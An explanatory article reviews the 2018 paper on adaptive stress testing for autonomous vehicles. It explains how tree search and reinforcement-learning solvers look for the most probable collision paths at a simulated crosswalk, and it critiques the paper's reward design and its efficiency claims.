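# Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles: the 2018 paper by Koren, Alsaif, Lee and Kochenderfer and its pedestrian-crossing study

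## The testing problem and the aircraft work behind the paper

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for searching a simulation for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to test software that warns pilots of an impending collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied it to cars. Mark Koren and Saud Alsaif, who contributed equally, wrote the seven-page 2018 paper at Stanford University with Mykel Kochenderfer, and with Ritchie Lee of Carnegie Mellon University's Silicon Valley campus. It appeared at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in Changshu, Suzhou, China, on 26–30 June 2018, and on the preprint server arXiv in February 2019.

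Koren and colleagues studied how to test the decision-making program of an autonomous vehicle, which takes in sensor readings and decides, for example, when to brake. They call this program the system under test. Their method also uses a probabilistic model of everything around the program, in which a sudden lunge by a pedestrian is much less probable than an ordinary stride. They looked for the most probable chain of such events that ends in a collision. Their test case was a single car approaching a crosswalk, which they searched with both the tree search from the aircraft work and a new algorithm that trains a neural network.

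### Why ordinary testing meets so few failures

Accidents are so rare that a carmaker would have to drive its vehicles billions of miles on public roads to support a safety claim statistically, as O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. That testing would also put the public at risk.

Testing in simulation is safe, but failures are still rare. The simplest approach is direct Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing every random quantity from its model, running the scenario, recording whether it failed, and repeating. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that if two aircraft come dangerously close in one simulated encounter out of a billion, a reliable estimate of that rate takes billions of encounters. Failures are even harder to find in long scenarios, because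 they often require several unusual events in the right order. If a failure requires a one-in-ten event at each of six successive steps, random sampling will produce it about once in a million runs.

Other methods also address the problem. Importance sampling draws dangerous events more often than they actually occur and then reweights the results. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that no failure exists, but it is difficult to apply to large systems, so its users often simplify the model or check only part of it. AST cannot provide such a proof. If a run finds no failure, the system may be safe from that starting point, or the search may just have been too short.

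Finding just any failure is a poor goal, though. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the long journal account of the method, observe that in many domains a failure is almost always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driving program to avoid a crash. A search that ignores probability can fill its output with such cases, which give a designer nothing to fix. Probability also matters when deciding whether a fix is worthwhile. A collision-avoidance system could guard against sudden, violent manoeuvres by intervening earlier, but it would then raise more alerts in ordinary flight, so the decision depends on how often such manoeuvres happen.

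The ranking is only as accurate as the probability model behind it. Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive, so they judged some sudden manoeuvres to be rarer in reality than the model implied. The probability of the most likely failure path is also not the overall chance of failure, which includes every failing path.

### From a probability to a reward

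AST treats the search as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms do this by trial and error.

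The casting in AST is the reverse of what one might expect. The agent choosing actions is not the car or the collision-avoidance software. It is the environment, acting as an adversary. Write $a_t$ for the environment action at time step $t$ (how a pedestrian accelerates, say, or how far a sensor reading is off), $p(a_t \mid s_t)$ for its probability under the model, and $E$ for the set of states that count as failures. The objective is then

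$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{t_{\text{end}}-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{t_{\text{end}}-1} p(a_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{t_{\text{end}}} \in E .$$

The goal is to find the action sequence ending in failure whose step probabilities have the largest product. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the random disturbances are independent across time.

Reinforcement learning adds rewards up, whereas this objective multiplies. Logarithms close the gap, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Lee and colleagues therefore use a reward with three cases:

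$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run is over and } s \in E \\ -d & \text{if the run is over and } s \notin E \\ \log p(a \mid s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a constant bonus for reaching a failure, and $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failure. The miss distance lets the solver distinguish a near miss from a run in which nothing happened, which can greatly speed up the search. Future rewards are not discounted, so an improbable event reduces the total reward by the same amount whether it happens early or late in the run.

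Suppose one failing run has steps with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. Their product is 0.01, and their natural logarithms add up to −4.6. Another failing run has steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, which give a product of 0.00081 and a sum of −7.1. Both runs receive the same failure bonus, $R_E$, so the run with a few mildly unlikely events scores higher than the run with a single very unlikely one. If $R_E$ were zero, a harmless run that missed by one unit and contained only near-certain steps would score about −1 and beat both failures. The gap between the bonus and the miss penalty therefore has to be large enough to outweigh the low probability of the failing runs.

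(Lee and colleagues justify the move from sum to product by the "convexity" of the logarithm. The logarithm is in fact concave, but nothing hangs on it: the step only needs the logarithm to increase with its argument, and it does.)

Koren and colleagues kept the three-case shape for the car, with a different measure in place of the log-probability. They also kept the interface, through which the solver controls the simulator with three functions:

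- INITIALIZE puts the simulator back in its starting state.
- STEP applies one environment action, moves the simulation forward by one time step, and returns the probability of that transition and whether the new state lies in $E$.
- ISTERMINAL returns true if the run has reached a failure or its time limit.

None of these requires any knowledge of how the system under test works inside.

### Hidden state and replayed seeds

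The 2015 aircraft work tested a prototype of ACAS X, the designated successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large airliners must carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, in the last minute or so before a possible collision, instruct the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. TCAS selects the instruction using a long set of hand-written rules. ACAS X looks up a penalty score for each possible instruction in a table that its designers computed in advance.

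The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was developing ACAS X, supplied the prototype as a compiled binary that the testers could run but not inspect. The program kept an internal memory between calls, and the testers could not read or set it. This makes the problem awkward to treat as an MDP, because the Markov assumption fails given the information available to the solver, and the solver cannot return to a promising point partway through a run and try something else from there.

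Lee and colleagues worked around this by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A computer generates random numbers with a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. If every random event in the simulator uses this procedure, fixing the seed at each step fixes everything that happens in that step. The solver chose the seeds, and the simulator turned each one into an environment action. To return to an earlier state, the solver reset the simulator and replayed the seeds that had led there. The list of seeds could therefore represent the state without the solver knowing what was in the program's memory.

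The scheme requires little of a simulator, since most software already lets a user set the seed. Its drawback is that neighbouring seeds produce unrelated actions, so seed 5 might produce a gentle turn and seed 6 a steep dive. A solver that works through seeds can therefore draw another action, but it cannot slightly adjust a good one.

### How the tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree with the starting state at its root. Each branch is a seed, and each node stands for the sequence of seeds leading to it. Every iteration resets the simulator and plays one complete run, to failure or to the time limit. The search can therefore revisit a state by replaying its seeds, without needing extra runs.

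At a node already in the tree, the algorithm has to decide between a seed it has tried there and a new one. The supply of seeds is vast, and if it always drew a new one it would never learn which of the old ones were any good. Progressive widening sets a limit. With $N(s)$ visits to a node so far, the algorithm draws a new seed only if the number already tried there is below $kN(s)^{\alpha}$. The aircraft experiments used $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$. Put into the formula, these values allow about 25 seeds at a node after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000 (a calculation from the formula, not a figure in the article). When the limit rules out a new seed, the algorithm selects the existing seed $x$ with the highest value of

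$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}} .$$

$Q(s,x)$ is the average reward that followed when earlier runs used seed $x$ at this node, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times they used it. The square-root term is a bonus for seeds with few trials, so that a seed whose first rewards were low by chance can be tried again. The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

Selection continues down the tree until the run reaches a state that has no node. The algorithm then expands the tree by one node and finishes the run with a rollout: it draws all the remaining seeds uniformly at random, which amounts to ordinary simulation from that point on. When the run is over, the algorithm updates every node it passed through inside the tree. It adds one to the count and shifts the average towards the new result $q$, the reward collected from that node to the end:

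$$Q(s,x) \leftarrow Q(s,x) + \frac{q - Q(s,x)}{N(s,x)} .$$

Over many iterations, the runs concentrate on openings that have led to failures or near-failures and are only slightly less probable. The best run often occurs during a rollout, and the tree does not store rollouts step by step, so Lee and colleagues separately record the highest total reward so far and the seeds that produced it. The search outputs this list of seeds, and feeding it back into the simulator reproduces the failure.

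### What the search found in the aircraft software

The journal article reports results for development versions of ACAS X, not the final version. A failure was a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulation assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay of five seconds for an initial instruction and three for a later one. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction.

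With two aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters, using 2,000 iterations for each. The starting positions came from a statistical model of US radar data, set up to give encounters that were likely to end badly, and the search then pushed each one towards a collision, so the result is not an accident rate. In one typical failure, the software told a pilot to climb, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's delay, and the climb then began from below the other aircraft. The software reversed the instruction too late. In other cases the pilot first manoeuvred hard against the instruction, which real pilots do not normally do. Lee and colleagues describe many of the failures they found as operationally very rare, so even the most likely failure from a given start can be far-fetched.

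The three-aircraft encounters produced a more useful result. The aircraft started at equal spacing on a circle, all heading for its centre, and the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Several of these had the same cause. ACAS X units coordinate in pairs, exchanging messages to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. With three aircraft, one can receive contradictory messages from the other two. Normally it then stays level while the others pass above and below. In the failures, all three received contradictory messages at once. The software gave them all the same vertical rate, so they closed in without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of this design fault, but the search found it using only the compiled binary, without access to the software's internal workings.

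In a separate experiment that used only two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues compared the tree search with direct sampling. They gave both methods the same computing time on the same laptop. The tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the computing time increased, while direct sampling found none at any of the time limits they tried.

They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side on the same seeds, with a reward for making one system fail while the other stayed safe. Starting from 2,700 encounters and keeping the ten best paths from each, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. Paths from the same encounter tend to be similar, so the number of distinct starting encounters is probably a better comparison. It was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. The FAA approved ACAS X for fixed-wing airplanes in 2020 but had not certified a commercial version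 as of early 2026, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet.

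## How the pedestrian crossing was set up as a search

Koren and colleagues built their simulator from interchangeable parts: the pedestrians, the car's sensors, a tracker that smooths the sensor readings, the driving program and the car's motion. A manufacturer could substitute its own driving program or sensor model without changing the rest. Koren and colleagues chose the simplest scene they thought representative, because they mainly wanted to show how differently the two solvers scale.

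### The road and the starting positions

One car drives at 25 miles per hour (11.17 m/s) along a two-lane neighbourhood road with no other traffic. Koren and colleagues sized the road and crosswalk according to California's regulations. They measured positions from the point where the crosswalk's centre line meets the middle of the car's lane, with $x$ running along the road and $y$ across it. Every pedestrian starts on the crosswalk's centre line and walks straight across.

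| Scenario | Pedestrians | Starting $y$ | Starting velocity across the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | −2 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 2 | One | −4 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 3 | Two, facing each other | −2 m and 5 m | 1.4 m/s and −1.4 m/s |

Elsewhere in the paper, Koren and colleagues give the pedestrian's starting speed as 1.5 m/s, the average human walking speed, and do not explain the difference. They also leave out how far away the car starts, how long a time step lasts, and exactly where the road begins, which anyone repeating the work would need to know.

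Later material gives possible values for all of these, though the 2018 runs may have used others. An undated *Tutorial* for a public code package includes a version of the same crossing, with a road that runs from $y = -1.5$ m to $y = 4.5$ m, making two lanes of 3 m each. The car starts 35 m from the crosswalk, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. A collision occurs when a pedestrian is within 2.5 m of the car along the road and within 1.4 m of it across the road. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) also gives 35 m as the car's starting distance. With these values, a pedestrian at −2 m starts half a metre from the edge of the road, one at −4 m starts 2.5 m from it, and the one at 5 m starts half a metre beyond the far edge.

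Koren and colleagues tried time limits of 50, 75 and 100 steps for the tree search and found that only the 100-step limit covered the whole scenario.

### Six numbers per pedestrian

At every step the solver picks six numbers for each pedestrian, so it picks twelve in the third scenario:

$$a = [\,a_x,\; a_y,\; \epsilon_{v_x},\; \epsilon_{v_y},\; \epsilon_x,\; \epsilon_y\,]$$

The solver chooses six numbers, which set everything in the simulation that would otherwise be random. The first two are the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road. The other four are errors that the simulator adds to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's velocity and position. The search can therefore cause a collision through the pedestrian's movements, faulty sensors, or both.

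To measure how unusual each choice is, Koren and colleagues modelled all six numbers as independent Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with a mean of zero. The pedestrian is therefore most likely to keep walking at a constant velocity, and the sensor is most likely to make no error. The modelled pedestrian also doesn't react to the car, and is as likely to speed up in front of it as to slow down. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour could depend on where the pedestrian and vehicle are and on whether the pedestrian is paying attention, and they leave a more realistic model to future work.

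They set the spread of the distribution with values of 0.01 for lateral acceleration, 0.1 for longitudinal acceleration and 0.1 for sensor noise. The paper is ambiguous about whether these are standard deviations or variances. It labels them $\sigma$, the usual symbol for a standard deviation, but describes them as diagonal elements of the covariance matrix, which are variances (squared standard deviations). The *Tutorial* and the later AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.rewards.example_av_reward* both use them as variances. If they are variances, the standard deviations are 0.1 m/s² for lateral acceleration and about 0.32 m/s² for longitudinal acceleration.

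The direction of "longitudinal" is also ambiguous. Koren and colleagues say they chose the values to encourage pedestrians to cross the street "with some lateral movement", which suggests that longitudinal means the pedestrian's forward direction, across the road. Both code packages instead give the larger value to acceleration along the road. This affects which collisions count as likely, because the code penalises a pedestrian's veering towards the car fairly lightly but a change of walking pace heavily.

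### What the car measures and how it drives

The car receives each pedestrian's true position and velocity plus the errors chosen by the solver. An alpha-beta tracker then smooths these measurements. It predicts where the pedestrian should be from the previous estimate, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and corrects its estimates by part of the difference. With a time step $\Delta t$ and a difference $r$ between measured and predicted position, the corrections are

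$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \hat{x} + \alpha r, \qquad \hat{v} \leftarrow \hat{v} + \frac{\beta}{\Delta t}\, r .$$

Koren and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.85$ and $\beta = 0.005$. If a pedestrian appears a metre from the predicted spot, the tracker moves its position estimate by 85 cm but, with steps of 0.1 seconds, changes its velocity estimate by only 0.05 m/s. Because the tracker smooths position so little, a false reading reaches the driving program almost unchanged, but one correct reading then removes most of the error. To mislead the car for a full second, the solver has to add errors at nearly every step and incur a penalty for each. Accelerating a pedestrian incurs a penalty only once but changes the pedestrian's velocity for the rest of the run.

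In the *Tutorial*'s version the tracker uses only the measured positions and never reads the measured velocities. Two of the six numbers therefore have no effect on the car at all, though the solver still pays for them whenever they differ from zero. (This is a reading of the code, and the 2018 simulator may have worked differently.)

The driving program is a modified Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance, which Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000. The *Tutorial*'s code computes the car's acceleration as

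$$\dot v = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_{\min} + vT_h + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max} b}} .$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ is the desired speed of 11.17 m/s, $s$ is the gap to whatever is ahead, and $\Delta v$ is the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap $s^*$ combines a minimum of 4 m, the distance the car covers in $T_h = 1.5$ seconds, and a term that grows with $\Delta v$. The maximum acceleration $a_{\max}$ is 3 m/s² and the comfortable braking rate $b$ is 2 m/s². In an emergency the car can brake at up to 9 m/s².

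The original model does not account for pedestrians, so Koren and colleagues adapted it to treat the closest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle to follow. Since someone crossing the road barely moves along it, the car slows down and stops before the crosswalk. For a pedestrian in the road 35 m ahead, the formula gives a desired gap of about 46 m and braking of about 5 m/s².

The program's weakness is that it responds only to pedestrians in the road. If nobody is in the road, the car keeps to its desired speed, even when a pedestrian on the kerb is walking briskly towards the crosswalk. Koren and colleagues acknowledge this in the paper: "Our modified IDM is not a safe model". They wanted to show that the search could find bad driving, so a program with a known fault suited them. The choice does make the test easier, since the fault was large and simple.

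The search can exploit the same rule through sensor errors. An error in $y$ can make the program place a pedestrian on the kerb when the pedestrian is already in the road. An error in $x$ can make the pedestrian seem further away, so the car brakes less.

The starting position decides how much warning the car gets. With the *Tutorial*'s distances, a pedestrian who walks at 1.4 m/s from −2 m enters the road after 0.4 seconds, when the car is still 31 m away. One who starts at −4 m enters after 1.8 seconds, when the car is 15 m away. An emergency stop from 11.17 m/s takes about 7 m, so the car should be able to stop in both cases. Yet Koren and colleagues say that a pedestrian who starts at −4 m and just keeps walking should be hit. Their simulator therefore probably differed from the later code in the car's starting distance or some other constant. In the *Tutorial*'s own example, the pedestrian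 walks at 1 m/s from −4 m and enters the road when the car is less than 7 m away, too close to stop. These distances and times are calculated from the published constants and do not appear in either source. Anyone trying to reproduce the 2018 results would have to resolve this discrepancy first, because a small change in timing decides whether the second scenario needs any unusual behaviour to cause a collision.

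### The reward

In place of the log-probability in the aircraft reward, Koren and colleagues used a function of the Mahalanobis distance $M$, which measures how far an action lies from the expected one, scaled by how much each component normally varies. Because the expected action here is zero and the six components are independent, it reduces to

$$M(a) = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}},$$

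where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of component $i$. The full reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \in E \\ -10000 - 1000 \times \text{DIST} & \text{if } s \notin E \text{ and } t \ge T \\ -\log(1 + M) & \text{if } s \notin E \text{ and } t < T \end{cases}$$

$E$ is the set of collision states, $T$ is the step limit, and DIST is the distance in metres between the car and the closest pedestrian.

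Suppose at one step a pedestrian accelerates longitudinally at 0.5 m/s² and the other five numbers are zero. If 0.1 is a variance, as it is labeled in the text, the standard deviation is 0.316, so $M = 0.5/0.316 = 1.58$ and the penalty is $\log(2.58) = 0.95$. If 0.1 is a standard deviation, $M = 5$ and the penalty is $\log(6) = 1.79$. An action of all zeros has zero penalty under either reading.

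Ordinary randomness is penalized too. If all six numbers are drawn from the Gaussian model itself, $M$ averages about 2.3 and the penalty about 1.2 per step, or roughly 120 over 100 steps (a calculation from the model, not a figure in the paper). The single most probable path has a penalty close to zero, because the pedestrian walks in a nearly perfect line and the sensors make almost no errors, but a typical run has small disturbances throughout.

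A run without a collision receives a penalty of at least 10,000, which is far larger than the step penalties could plausibly add up to, so even a very improbable collision scores better than no collision.

The distance term is a hint to the search, like the miss distance in the aircraft reward. A run that ends with the pedestrian 3 m from the car scores −13,000, and one that ends with them 20 m apart scores −30,000. Koren and colleagues report that the hint makes the search converge faster. But DIST is the distance at the end of the run, not the closest approach. If the car narrowly misses a pedestrian and drives on for three more seconds, it ends more than 30 m away and the run scores badly. A run in which the car stops and the pedestrian lingers in front of it scores much better, although it may have been less dangerous. Early in the search, the hint could therefore favour runs in which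 pedestrians walk into a stationary car.

### Whether the reward picks out the most likely path

Koren and colleagues call the Mahalanobis distance a "proxy" for the probability of an action. It works well for a single step because, under a Gaussian model, a larger $M$ always means a less probable action, so $-\log(1+M)$ ranks individual actions correctly. But the solver maximises a sum over many steps, and adding up these penalties can rank whole paths in the wrong order.

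The logarithm of a Gaussian probability density is a constant minus $M^2/2$. A penalty that matched the model would therefore grow with the square of $M$, but $\log(1+M)$ grows more and more slowly as $M$ increases. For example, two failing paths could have equal length, with one step of $M = 10$ in path A, ten steps of $M = 1$ in path B, and $M = 0$ at all other steps. The total penalties below are a reader's calculation from the formulas, not a test Koren and colleagues ran.

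| Penalty at each step | Path A: one step with $M = 10$ | Path B: ten steps with $M = 1$ | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log(1+M)$, the 2018 paper | 2.40 | 6.93 | A |
| $M$, later papers | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| $M^2/2$, the Gaussian model | 50 | 5 | B |

The 2018 reward gives path A the better score, even though path B is $e^{45}$ times as probable under the Gaussian model, or about $3 \times 10^{19}$ times. In the direction with variance 0.01, path A could be a pedestrian who accelerates at 1 m/s² for one step, and path B one who accelerates at 0.1 m/s² for ten steps. The sudden change in speed then scores better than a gradual change of the same size.

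The reason is that the two penalties differ in how much they grow when an already unusual action becomes more unusual. Raising $M$ from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the 2018 penalty, but raising it from 9 to 10 adds only about 0.10, so the total penalty is smaller when all the unusual behaviour is concentrated in a few steps. Under the Gaussian model the same two increases add 0.5 and 9.5, so the total is smaller when the behaviour is spread out. The 2018 penalty would be exact if the probability density of an action fell in proportion to $1/(1+M)$, which would make extreme actions far more common than under a Gaussian.

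Later work removed the logarithm but did not square $M$. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) used $-M$ at each step for the same crossing in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) did the same in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describing $M$ only as "related to the log probability" of an action. Using $-M$ is an improvement because it no longer favours sudden changes over gradual ones of the same total size, but it doesn't favour the gradual ones either. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* recommends a step reward proportional to the log-probability. It uses the log of the density in an example about balancing a pole on a cart, but uses $M$ for the crosswalk.

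Using $-M^2/2$ would have been a simple correction. It would also have avoided a problem with the full log-density, which includes a constant term. With the 2018 variances, that constant is about +2.5 per step for one pedestrian, so a solver could raise its score by delaying the collision. Every version based on $M$ omits the constant, so an uneventful step leaves the score unchanged.

This weakens the claim that a collision found by the search is the most likely one, though the collision is still real, since the simulator reproduces it whatever the penalty. When two paths spread their unusual behaviour differently over time, the one with the better score in the 2018 paper is not necessarily more probable. The scores are safer to compare when one path has the smaller $M$ at every step, because all three penalties then rank the two paths the same way.

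Discounting adds a smaller distortion. Lee and colleagues used no discount, but Koren and colleagues trained their learning solver with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. A penalty 50 steps into a run then counts for 61 per cent of its full value, and one after 100 steps for 37 per cent. A one-in-a-hundred event at step 50 is penalised as if it were about a one-in-sixteen event. The solver can therefore improve its discounted total by postponing an unlikely action, even if the path becomes no more probable. Koren and colleagues state this discount only for the learning solver. If the tree search ran without one, the two solvers were optimising slightly different totals.

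## What the two solvers found and how to read the results

Koren and colleagues ran two solvers on the three crossings, the tree search from the aircraft work and a new solver that uses deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose the environment actions. They conclude that the new solver finds collisions that are more probable than those the tree search finds, and that it does so with far fewer calls to the simulator. Their results support the claim about probability better than the claim about simulator calls.

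### How the learning solver works

The network is feed-forward, so it keeps no memory from one time step to the next. At each step it receives four numbers for each pedestrian: position and velocity relative to the car, along and across the road. Its output is the mean of a Gaussian distribution over environment actions. With one pedestrian, it turns four numbers into six. The solver then draws the action at random:

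$$a \sim \mathcal{N}(\pi_\theta(s),\, \Sigma)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the network's output in state $s$, and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ sets how much each component varies around the mean. Training also adjusts $\Sigma$, which doesn't depend on the state. The random variation lets the solver try actions slightly different from the network's current output.

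Training starts with a batch of 4,000 simulator steps played with the current network, which is 40 runs if each lasts 100 steps. The solver then estimates the advantage of every action in the batch:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the total reward the solver can expect from state $s$ under its current policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$. A positive advantage means that the action was better than the policy's average. The solver knows neither quantity exactly, so it uses generalised advantage estimation, which combines a learned approximation of $V$ with the rewards $r_t$ that actually followed:

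$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \left[ r_{t+l} + \gamma V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l}) \right]$$

Each bracket measures how much better one step turned out than $V$ predicted. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how many later steps count. Lowering it makes the estimate depend more on the approximation of $V$ and less on the observed rewards, which vary more from run to run. Koren and colleagues report neither $\lambda$ nor the size of the network.

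Finally, the solver changes the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable, and starts a new batch. Trust region policy optimisation limits each change, because one lucky batch could otherwise push the network towards actions that rarely work. It measures the difference between the old and new action distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence and keeps the average below a set value, 0.1 in this study. Koren and colleagues found that batches smaller than 4,000 made the results vary too much.

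The tree search has less information because it receives only the seeds it has tried and the resulting rewards, not positions or velocities. Koren and colleagues gave it 2,000 iterations and limited each run to 100 steps. Each seed fixes all six numbers at once, or all twelve with two pedestrians. If a seed produces a useful turn towards the car together with a large sensor error, the search cannot keep the turn and drop the error, whereas the network can adjust each component separately.

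The network needs extra information about the simulator's internal state, which a tester may be unable to access in a large commercial simulator. Koren and Kochenderfer later called this requirement "an undesirable relaxation of the black-box simulator assumption".

### The scores and the step counts

The two solvers had separate implementations, so Koren and colleagues compared them by the number of simulator steps they used instead of by running time. The reward is the total penalty along the collision path, and a value closer to zero is better.

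| Scenario | Steps, tree search | Steps, learning | Reward, learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, tree search without sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491 million | 800,000 | −62 | −131 | −71 |
| 2 | 1.85 million | 800,000 | −1.7 | −38 | −15 |
| 3 | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −52 | −161 | −104 |

For the column without sensor noise, Koren and colleagues rescored the tree search's paths as if every sensor error had been zero. They do not report rerunning the simulator without the errors, and without them the car might have avoided some of those collisions.

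The learning solver scores better in every scenario, even against the rescored paths. But the table lists only one reward per solver and scenario, with no spread across repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a gap like the one between −62 and −71 is due to luck.

Scenario 2 is the only one where the best possible score is known. Koren and colleagues say the car hits a pedestrian who just keeps walking, and if so, the best score is zero. The learning solver came within 1.7 of zero, which is good evidence that it can remove unnecessary disturbances. But a tester wouldn't need a search to find this collision. If Koren and colleagues are right, one run with every action set to zero would produce it in at most 100 steps, compared with the learning solver's 800,000.

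### How the pedestrians moved

In scenario 1 both solvers send the pedestrian into the road and then towards the car. The tree search's pedestrian almost stops, then turns hard left into the car. The learning solver's pedestrian follows a smoother curve, which needs less acceleration. The smoother path scored better even though the 2018 reward penalises a gradual manoeuvre more heavily than a sudden one of the same total size. It would probably also score better under the Gaussian model itself.

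In both solvers' paths for scenario 2, the pedestrians walk almost straight ahead and the car hits them. The paper's plots of this scenario reach only 2 m to either side of the crosswalk's centre line, whereas those for scenario 1 extend 12 m up the road towards the approaching car.

Scenario 3 has two pedestrians. In both solvers' paths, the car hits the second one, who starts on the far side and moves much like the pedestrian in scenario 1. The solvers move the first pedestrian, whom the car does not hit, differently. In the tree search's path, this pedestrian holds course for a while and then accelerates hard towards the other side of the road. In the learning solver's path, the pedestrian turns slightly right at the start and then walks on with hardly any acceleration. Koren and colleagues say the early turn leaves the second pedestrian closer to the car. They attribute the tree search's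 wasteful path to its seeds, because a seed that moves the second pedestrian well also moves the first, whether or not that movement is useful.

### Did learning need less than 1 per cent of the steps?

Koren and colleagues write that the learning solver converged in less than 1 per cent of the steps the tree search required, and that it needed "orders of magnitude fewer" steps in every scenario, but their table contradicts this for scenario 2.

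For the tree search, Koren and colleagues averaged the steps over 100 separate searches and then multiplied the average by 100, to represent the number "needed to have confidence in the results". They did not apply this factor to the learning solver, although its training is random too. Dividing the tree search's figures by 100 gives the average number of steps in a single search. The percentages below are a reader's calculation.

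| Scenario | Learning steps as a share of the published tree-search figure | Tree-search steps per single search | Learning steps relative to a single search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 4.91 million | 16% |
| 2 | 43% | 18,500 | 43 times as many |
| 3 | 0.06% | 16.1 million | 6% |

Compared with the other solver, the learning solver needed about one-sixth as much computation per search in scenario 1, 43 times as much in scenario 2, and one-sixteenth as much in scenario 3.

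These ratios still compare counts taken at different stopping points. The tree search's count ends at the first collision in any rollout, before the search has settled on a path or improved its probability, while the learning solver's count runs until convergence, which Koren and colleagues do not define. This favours the tree search, so the learning solver would compare better than the last column suggests if both were measured at the same stage.

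The learning solver's advantage depends on how many steps a full tree search takes, and the published settings are puzzling on this point. If the search played 2,000 runs of at most 100 steps, it would use at most 200,000 steps, yet the average first collision in scenario 1 took 4.91 million. The figures make sense if the search spent 2,000 iterations choosing the first action, fixed it, spent another 2,000 on the second, and so on. The total could then reach 20 million steps. Koren and colleagues' comment that the algorithm "does not commit" to the colliding actions until later also fits this reading. The learning solver would need 4 per cent of those 20 million steps in scenario 1 and 5 per cent in scenario 3, which is a large reduction but still not the one the paper reports. Anyone repeating the comparison should run both solvers to a fixed number of steps and plot the best score so far.

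The claim about scaling is based on comparing one pedestrian with two. The tree search takes 3.3 times as many steps in scenario 3 (two pedestrians) as in scenario 1 (one pedestrian), while the learning solver takes a quarter more. Koren and colleagues predicted a difference in this direction, but this is a single comparison, and the second pedestrian also changes how the car behaves.

### Why the tree search's paths score so badly

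Koren and colleagues attribute most of the gap in reward to sensor noise. The most probable collision has almost no sensor errors, and the learning solver's paths also have very little noise. They write that the tree search leaves "very small numbers" throughout the noise, and these add up over a long run.

A rough calculation suggests that the problem went further. The tree search draws new seeds uniformly, so the seeds produce ordinary random disturbances, as Lee and colleagues explain. In a run with no optimisation, the average penalty per step would be about 1.2 with one pedestrian and 1.47 with two, or about 0.77 and 1.03 if only the accelerations are counted. The table shows these averages multiplied by 100 steps.

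| Scenario | Tree search | Ordinary random draws | Tree search without sensor noise | Ordinary random accelerations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −131 | −120 | −71 | −77 |
| 3 | −161 | −147 | −104 | −103 |

The "ordinary" columns are a reader's estimate and do not appear in the paper. They assume that the collision paths lasted nearly the full 100 steps. Koren and colleagues do not report this, but a pedestrian would need a fairly long simulation to walk several metres up the road towards a car. If the paths were much shorter, the tree search did worse than random draws at each step.

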